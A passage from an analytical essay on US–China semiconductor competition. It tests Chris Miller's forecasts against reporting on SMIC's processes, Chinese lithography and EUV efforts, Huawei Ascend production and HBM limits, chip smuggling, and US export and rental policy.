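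N+3 is still an impressive use of DUV machines. Its finest wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*, compared with 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop chips. Double patterning with DUV reaches only about 38 to 40 nm, so SMIC must be using additional patterning steps on these layers. But fine wiring alone doesn't make a chip dense, and N+3 fits 38 percent fewer transistors into the same area than the densest design on the Intel process used for those laptop chips.

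SMIC is also working on a true 5nm process. *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 American Enterprise Institute report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, cites estimates that the process would cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. Miller is a fellow at the institute but did not work on the report.

### Chinese-made machines

Chinese toolmakers have advanced unevenly. In 2025 they supplied more than 40 percent of the etching and deposition tools that Chinese factories bought, 25 percent of the measuring tools and 18 percent of the lithography tools. Most of those lithography tools were for older chips or for packaging. Naura, which makes etching and deposition tools, became the world's fifth-largest maker of chipmaking equipment by sales. Miller's ten-year estimate may be too harsh for companies like Naura, though Naura's large sales in a protected market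 don't prove that its tools are as good as foreign ones.

For lithography, ten years looks like an underestimate. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, and compared it to a model ASML introduced in 2008. Goldman Sachs has put the gap with ASML at about 20 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools*.

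The Straits Times reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026) that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had started making immersion machines by July 2026. It had absorbed engineers from Yuliangsheng and from the older state toolmaker SMEE. It planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML ships about 130 in a typical year. The first machines are for testing on the production lines of SMIC and other chipmakers. Aishengna has published no figures for speed or accuracy, and many critical parts still come from Japan. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase warned that building a handful of machines is very different from building ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. Miller makes the same argument about EUV, a newer technology.

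However, Aishengna has buyers waiting. Since the end of 2025, Chinese factories have had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. This requirement gives Chinese toolmakers production experience they couldn't easily get before, which may help them with reliability, the problem Miller thinks is hardest.

### Chinese EUV

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). Huawei coordinates the wider programme, which involves thousands of engineers. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* reported that the prototype produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. The government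 wants it to make them by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic.

Other Chinese groups are developing light sources. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed one with an output of 15 watts and said that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it is still three to five years from mass production.

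| Chinese project | Reported result | Commercial benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao Silex light source | 15 watts | About 600 watts (ASML) |
| Harbin Institute of Technology light source | About 100 watts | About 600 watts (ASML) |
| Lin Nan's laser-driven light source | 3.42% of energy converted to EUV light | About 5.5% |
| Shenzhen prototype machine | EUV light, no working chips | Continuous chip production |

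Power matters because each patch of the wafer needs a certain dose of light. With the same optics and film, a 15-watt source would take 40 times as long as a 600-watt source to deliver that dose.

Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thought China's announcements of progress might be meant to persuade the US and its allies that their restrictions were pointless. He said China had announced an older type of lithography machine a few years earlier, but he had not yet heard of a factory using it for mass production.

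The Shenzhen prototype suggests that China has moved faster than many outsiders expected. It also exposes a gap in Miller's argument about smuggling. He told Smith that smuggling a whole EUV machine was almost impossible, since each one fills several aircraft and needs ASML staff to run it. He was probably right about whole machines, but the Shenzhen team obtained parts. It is too early to judge his main forecast, made in 2023, that even if China had its own EUV machines within five years, it would remain well behind because ASML would have moved on to a better generation. Beijing's 2028 target is for a first working chip, which is much easier to achieve than a machine ready for mass production.

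### The machines China still imports

SMIC's progress since 2023 has depended on foreign lithography. Chinese buyers took 70 percent of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. ASML sold 129 of these machines that year, so Chinese buyers legally bought about 90, for roughly $5 billion to $7 billion.

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that those 90 machines could support several million 7nm-class wafers. At the speed Patel and colleagues assumed in 2023, they could support somewhat fewer, about 180,000 a month or nearly 2.2 million a year. Both figures are upper limits, because many of the machines went to factories making memory or older chips, and a 7nm factory also needs other scarce tools and a reasonable yield.

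In his July 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Miller wrote that the most important uncertainty about the export controls was how fast China could expand its own chip production. China's imports of lithography machines suggest that a lack of these machines won't be the main limit on that expansion for a while. The imports also show that China is far from self-sufficient, since it still relies on ASML's machines for every advanced chip it makes. Those machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, often from ASML.

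Fedasiuk and Torres want to use that dependence. They propose to:

- control lithography machines according to what they can do, rather than what the buyer says they are for;
- presume that any export of advanced lithography machines to China should be refused, whoever the buyer is;
- stop ASML and other allied firms from servicing machines in China that can make near-frontier chips.

They acknowledge that this would cost ASML sales and cause friction with the Dutch government, and that China would probably retaliate. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban the sale and servicing of immersion machines for five leading Chinese companies and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar rules. It had not become law by August.

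China's share of ASML's machine sales has fallen from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025 and about 20 percent in 2026. Earlier stockpiling is a likelier cause than domestic competition, which can't explain much of the drop because Aishengna plans to build only five machines this year.

In 2023, Miller argued against controls on older technology on the grounds that China could replace the tools itself. That argument is weak for immersion lithography today, but it would be stronger if Aishengna delivered its 20 machines in 2027 and SMIC could use them in production. A ban on servicing would give SMIC a strong incentive to help Aishengna get them working.

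## Does Miller expect Huawei's Ascend chips to replace Nvidia's in China?

Miller doesn't expect Huawei's Ascend chips to replace Nvidia's in China soon. He thinks Huawei can't get enough advanced chips made to supply China's AI industry, so Chinese companies will keep buying, renting or smuggling chips designed by Nvidia, the American market leader. Ascend chips are AI accelerators, processors built to train and run AI models. They are much harder to make than the phone processors SMIC already makes for Huawei at scale.

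### What an accelerator needs

The Mate 60 Pro's processor covered 107 square millimetres. According to the research group Epoch AI, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, contains two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei shrank them to about 400 in the next chip, the Ascend 950, probably to improve yield. The table applies the simple defect model used for the phone chip to these larger dies, with two of the 2023 estimates of SMIC's defect density.

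| Die | Area | Yield at 0.14 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.65 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | 107 mm² | 86% | 50% |
| Ascend 950 (each of two) | 400 mm² | 57% | 7% |
| Ascend 910C (each of two) | 665 mm² | 39% | 1% |

SMIC has probably improved since 2023, and designers can switch off a faulty part of a large die and sell the rest. But a defect rate that a phone maker can tolerate may still ruin most accelerators.

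An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic dies and supply them with data. As Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND explained to Miller on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron were making HBM in August 2025, and the US had banned its sale to China in December 2024. The manufacturer then mounts the logic and memory on an interposer, a piece of silicon with thousands of fine connecting wires. A failure in this step, called advanced packaging, can waste every die in the package.

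Software is another obstacle. Developers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature, so Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to deliver less of their rated speed in practice.

### Miller's three measures

In his July 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Miller judged the export controls by looking at China's chipmaking, the quality of its AI models, and its share of the world market for AI infrastructure (the chips and servers in data centres).

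Miller thought the controls had made China a "marginal producer" of AI chips. Huawei would make only 200,000 in 2025, while in 2024 China had reportedly legally imported about 1 million Nvidia chips, which Nvidia had downgraded to satisfy the controls. The shortage also kept Huawei out of foreign markets. Miller found only one announced Ascend project outside China, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement.

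But Miller concluded that the controls had not seriously slowed the development of Chinese models. Models from Alibaba and DeepSeek performed about as well as American ones on benchmarks, even though DeepSeek's founder called the chip bans his company's main problem. Miller thought the chip shortage might matter more for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. DeepSeek had restricted access to its R1 model, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. Miller also cited media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might be unused, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage. He suspected that state-owned companies had bought many of them and managed their data centres badly.

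### The 200,000 figure and the dies from TSMC

Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, both gave the figure of 200,000 chips. Miller credits it to Lutnick, while Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) credits Kessler. Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that a congressman asked Kessler about Lutnick's recent statement at a House hearing on 12 June 2025, and Kessler confirmed that Huawei's Ascend capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000". Kessler also warned against taking too much comfort from the number, because China was catching up quickly.

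Huawei's actual output was much higher. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, published that July, had already mentioned projections of 700,000 or more that included dies from TSMC. Huawei had obtained those dies illicitly through two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir. Miller describes a single shell company that procured over 2 million chips for Huawei until 2024.

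Those 2 million "chips" were dies, and each Ascend 910C needs two, so they were enough for about 1 million 910Cs at most. That is still five times the 200,000 Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year, so Miller was right that Huawei's largest source was illicit production in Taiwan. Kessler's figure may be a fair estimate of what China could have made by itself, but it badly understates how many Ascend chips Chinese companies received.

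### Miller's Senate testimony

In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025, Miller said Huawei relied on South Korea for most or all of its HBM and on dies smuggled from Taiwan for most or all of its AI processors. He cited the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which had reviewed published forecasts. The median forecasts put China's capacity to make "sub-7nm" chips in 2026 and 2027 at less than 5 percent of the West's. Miller argued that because China has about 20 percent of the world economy, having only 5 percent of the world's AI computing power would be a major roadblock.

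The 5 percent figure covers only what China can make, but Chinese companies also use chips made elsewhere. They bought about a million from Nvidia in 2024 alone. Miller himself told the senators that big Chinese technology companies were training models in data centres abroad.

In November 2026, Miller wrote a *Financial Times* article, *The Chip War's Next Battleground*, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic as *المعركة التالية هي حرب الرقائق*. He estimated in it that overseas data centres and smuggled Nvidia chips might supply half of China's computing power or more. If so, and if Chinese-made chips came to 5 percent of the world total, China would have access to at least 10 percent. That is still well below its share of the world economy, so Miller's conclusion would still hold, but the disadvantage would be about half as large as he told the Senate.

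Miller also played down smuggling in his testimony. He saw "no evidence" that it was large enough to affect the strategic balance, and thought nobody could smuggle enough chips to build vast data centres. He cited American chip companies' view that smuggled chips were a "losing proposition" because they are hard to connect in large numbers, though those companies have an interest in saying so. He seems to have meant finished Nvidia chips, which would explain how he could also describe Huawei's dependence on smuggled dies in the same statement.

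Newer evidence is against him even on finished chips. SemiAnalysis, which tracks where AI chips end up, estimates in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. An Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022, uses very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At that rate, the smuggled chips would equal about a million H100s. Epoch AI puts Huawei's entire output for 2026 at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s.

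### Huawei's output in 2026

These estimates count different things, which makes them easy to confuse.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At most 200,000 in 2025 | Lutnick and Kessler | Ascend chips Huawei could make |
| 800,000 in 2025 | Epoch AI | Ascend chips produced, many with TSMC dies |
| 1.5 million in 2026 | Epoch AI | Ascend chips produced |
| Under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 | Epoch AI | Computing power of the chips produced |
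| Under 5% of the West's in 2026 and 2027 | Institute for Progress, cited by Miller | Capacity to make advanced chips |
| Over 1.5 gigawatts | SemiAnalysis | Power used by restricted Nvidia chips in China |

Huawei's 1.5 million chips are about a quarter of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, but each Huawei chip is much weaker. The Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion. At the higher precision used for many AI tasks, the better version of the 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei trails Nvidia by about four years in performance per chip and expects the gap to stay at three to four years until at least 2030.

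Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. That takes more electricity, which China has in abundance. Miller told the Senate that China could have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030. But this approach doesn't help if Huawei has too few chips to link.

Epoch AI's breakdown shows that memory is now the main constraint:

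- 750,000 of the chips are a version of the 950 with slower, cheaper memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT.
- 430,000 are older 910Cs using HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.
- 320,000 are the better version of the 950, about 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM and the rest with smuggled HBM.

Only about one chip in six therefore uses HBM made in China, which supports what Miller said about memory. His point about foreign logic dies is becoming outdated, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year.

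In November 2026, Miller still attributed China's shortage of AI chips mainly to SMIC. He contrasted SMIC with CXMT, which faces looser controls and has expanded quickly with imported tools. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year. CXMT's growth doesn't show whether that forecast was right, since most of its output is ordinary memory rather than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Epoch AI is right, the ban on HBM sales now limits Huawei more than the controls on SMIC's tools do. Heim said in 2025 that if he were running China, he would ask the US for HBM before asking for Nvidia chips.

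Demand for Huawei's Ascend chips is strong. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has booked half of Ascend 950 production, and Alibaba and Tencent have each ordered hundreds of thousands, according to Reuters reporting cited in China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, pointed out that Nvidia had never published the numbers behind this claim. A falling share could also mean that export controls had reduced Nvidia's sales and Huawei had not made up the difference.

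*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* is more optimistic about China's chips. When Beijing barred major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips, the newsletter took it as a sign that China had progressed far enough to do without them. The scale of smuggling and overseas renting since then suggests that Chinese companies don't think they can do without Nvidia's chips.

### Have Chinese models kept up?

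DeepSeek's V4 model is the best evidence that Ascend chips are a working alternative to Nvidia's. According to the online book *The Fab visualizations*, DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Ascend chips from the start and trained it on both Ascend 910Cs and Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek didn't disclose the proportions. V4 therefore shows that Huawei's chips can run a leading model for users, but not that they can train one without Nvidia's chips.

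*The Fab visualizations* also puts V4 three to six months behind the best American models on the hardest benchmarks, at about a seventh of the cost. That supports Miller's 2025 view that the controls had not seriously slowed Chinese models. But the small gap in model quality is poor evidence that Ascend can replace Nvidia, because DeepSeek still used Nvidia chips for part of the training, and Patel and colleagues write that Chinese labs use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips too.

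Others think the gap is growing. Laila Khawaja and Arthur Kroeber of Gavekal wrote on 30 November 2026 that Chinese developers were facing the fact that they were "falling farther behind" the leading American labs. Miller now emphasises money more than benchmarks. In his November article he wrote that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in August, while its American rival Anthropic had 65 times as much. He partly blamed the chip shortage for Chinese labs' difficulty in making a profit, which fits his earlier suspicion that the controls would hurt deployment more than training. But revenue exaggerates the difference in use, because Chinese labs charge less and give many of their models away.

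### Should the US sell China better chips?

The Trump administration has changed its policy on Nvidia's sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the limits set by export controls. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's processing speed but more memory bandwidth, so it is poor for training but good for inference. In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200, for a 25 percent fee.

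Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that sales would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. As long as those developers can buy Nvidia chips, they have little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's. Huawei then loses revenue and the users who would help it find and fix faults in CANN. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) similarly argues that cutting off American chips will push China to develop its own more effectively.

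Miller took the argument seriously enough to question Heim about it at length. Heim replied that moving away from CUDA is painful but a company only has to do it once, as Google did when it switched to its own chips. He also thought SMIC would keep improving whatever happened to Ascend, because sales of phone processors pay for its new processes. Rhodium Group added that Chinese companies would support Huawei even while buying from Nvidia. They fear another cutoff, and helping Huawei is also a way to get better Nvidia chips if Washington allows better exports whenever Huawei improves.

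The case for selling Nvidia chips to China depends on whether they would replace Huawei's. At present they mostly wouldn't, because Huawei can sell every Ascend chip it makes. Chinese companies would buy Nvidia chips as well, and China's total computing power would rise. Nvidia's sales could hurt Huawei more later in the decade, once Chinese HBM is plentiful and Huawei has to compete for customers.

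Miller opposes large sales of advanced chips to China. He told the Senate that they would undermine America's lead in computing power. A week later, he raised a commercial objection in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China* (2025), published in the *Washington Post*. He argued that Chinese cloud companies could use Nvidia's chips to compete with Amazon and Microsoft, which often earn more than 25 percent on the AI services they sell. Both American companies had backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have let Congress block such exports. The commercial objection is strongest for competition over customers outside China, since American cloud companies have little business to lose in China itself.

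It also marks a change of emphasis from 2023, when Miller liked that Chinese purchases helped fund the American chip industry. But China was then buying chips that the controls allowed, and the H200 was far above that limit.

At a House hearing in January 2026, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Lutnick told senators in April that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The first official confirmation that shipments had begun came at a hearing with Kessler on 14 July, according to Legis1.

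### Renting chips abroad

While the US was opening the way for H200 sales, it left Chinese companies free to rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Patience (2026) reports in *No Leather Jacket Required* that the US issued a rule restricting this on 16 November 2026.

Patel and colleagues had warned against such restrictions days earlier. They argued that when Chinese labs rent chips, American companies get the profits, and the US can see what the labs are doing and cut them off almost instantly. They argued too that renting makes China slightly less keen to use its own accelerators. Heim had also preferred renting to selling, because the US cannot control a chip in a Chinese data centre.

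If Miller is right about how much of China's computing power comes from overseas and smuggled chips, the rule could hurt Chinese labs badly. Miller noted in his November article that shares in Chinese AI companies fell after the US imposed the rule. It should also increase demand for Ascend chips, but Huawei can't make many more until it has more HBM.

Miller thinks the United States and China are heading for a confrontation over AI supply chains. In October 2025 Trump and Xi agreed at Busan to ease tariffs and some controls on chipmaking tools and rare earths. That truce expires in January 2027, and a summit in Shenzhen in November did not extend it. China still depends on foreign chipmaking tools, while Japan, whose companies supply equipment to American chipmakers, has warned that it could run out of the rare earth yttrium within months. Miller wrote that each government now thinks it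 may have the stronger bargaining position, and that negotiations fail when the two sides disagree about which is stronger.
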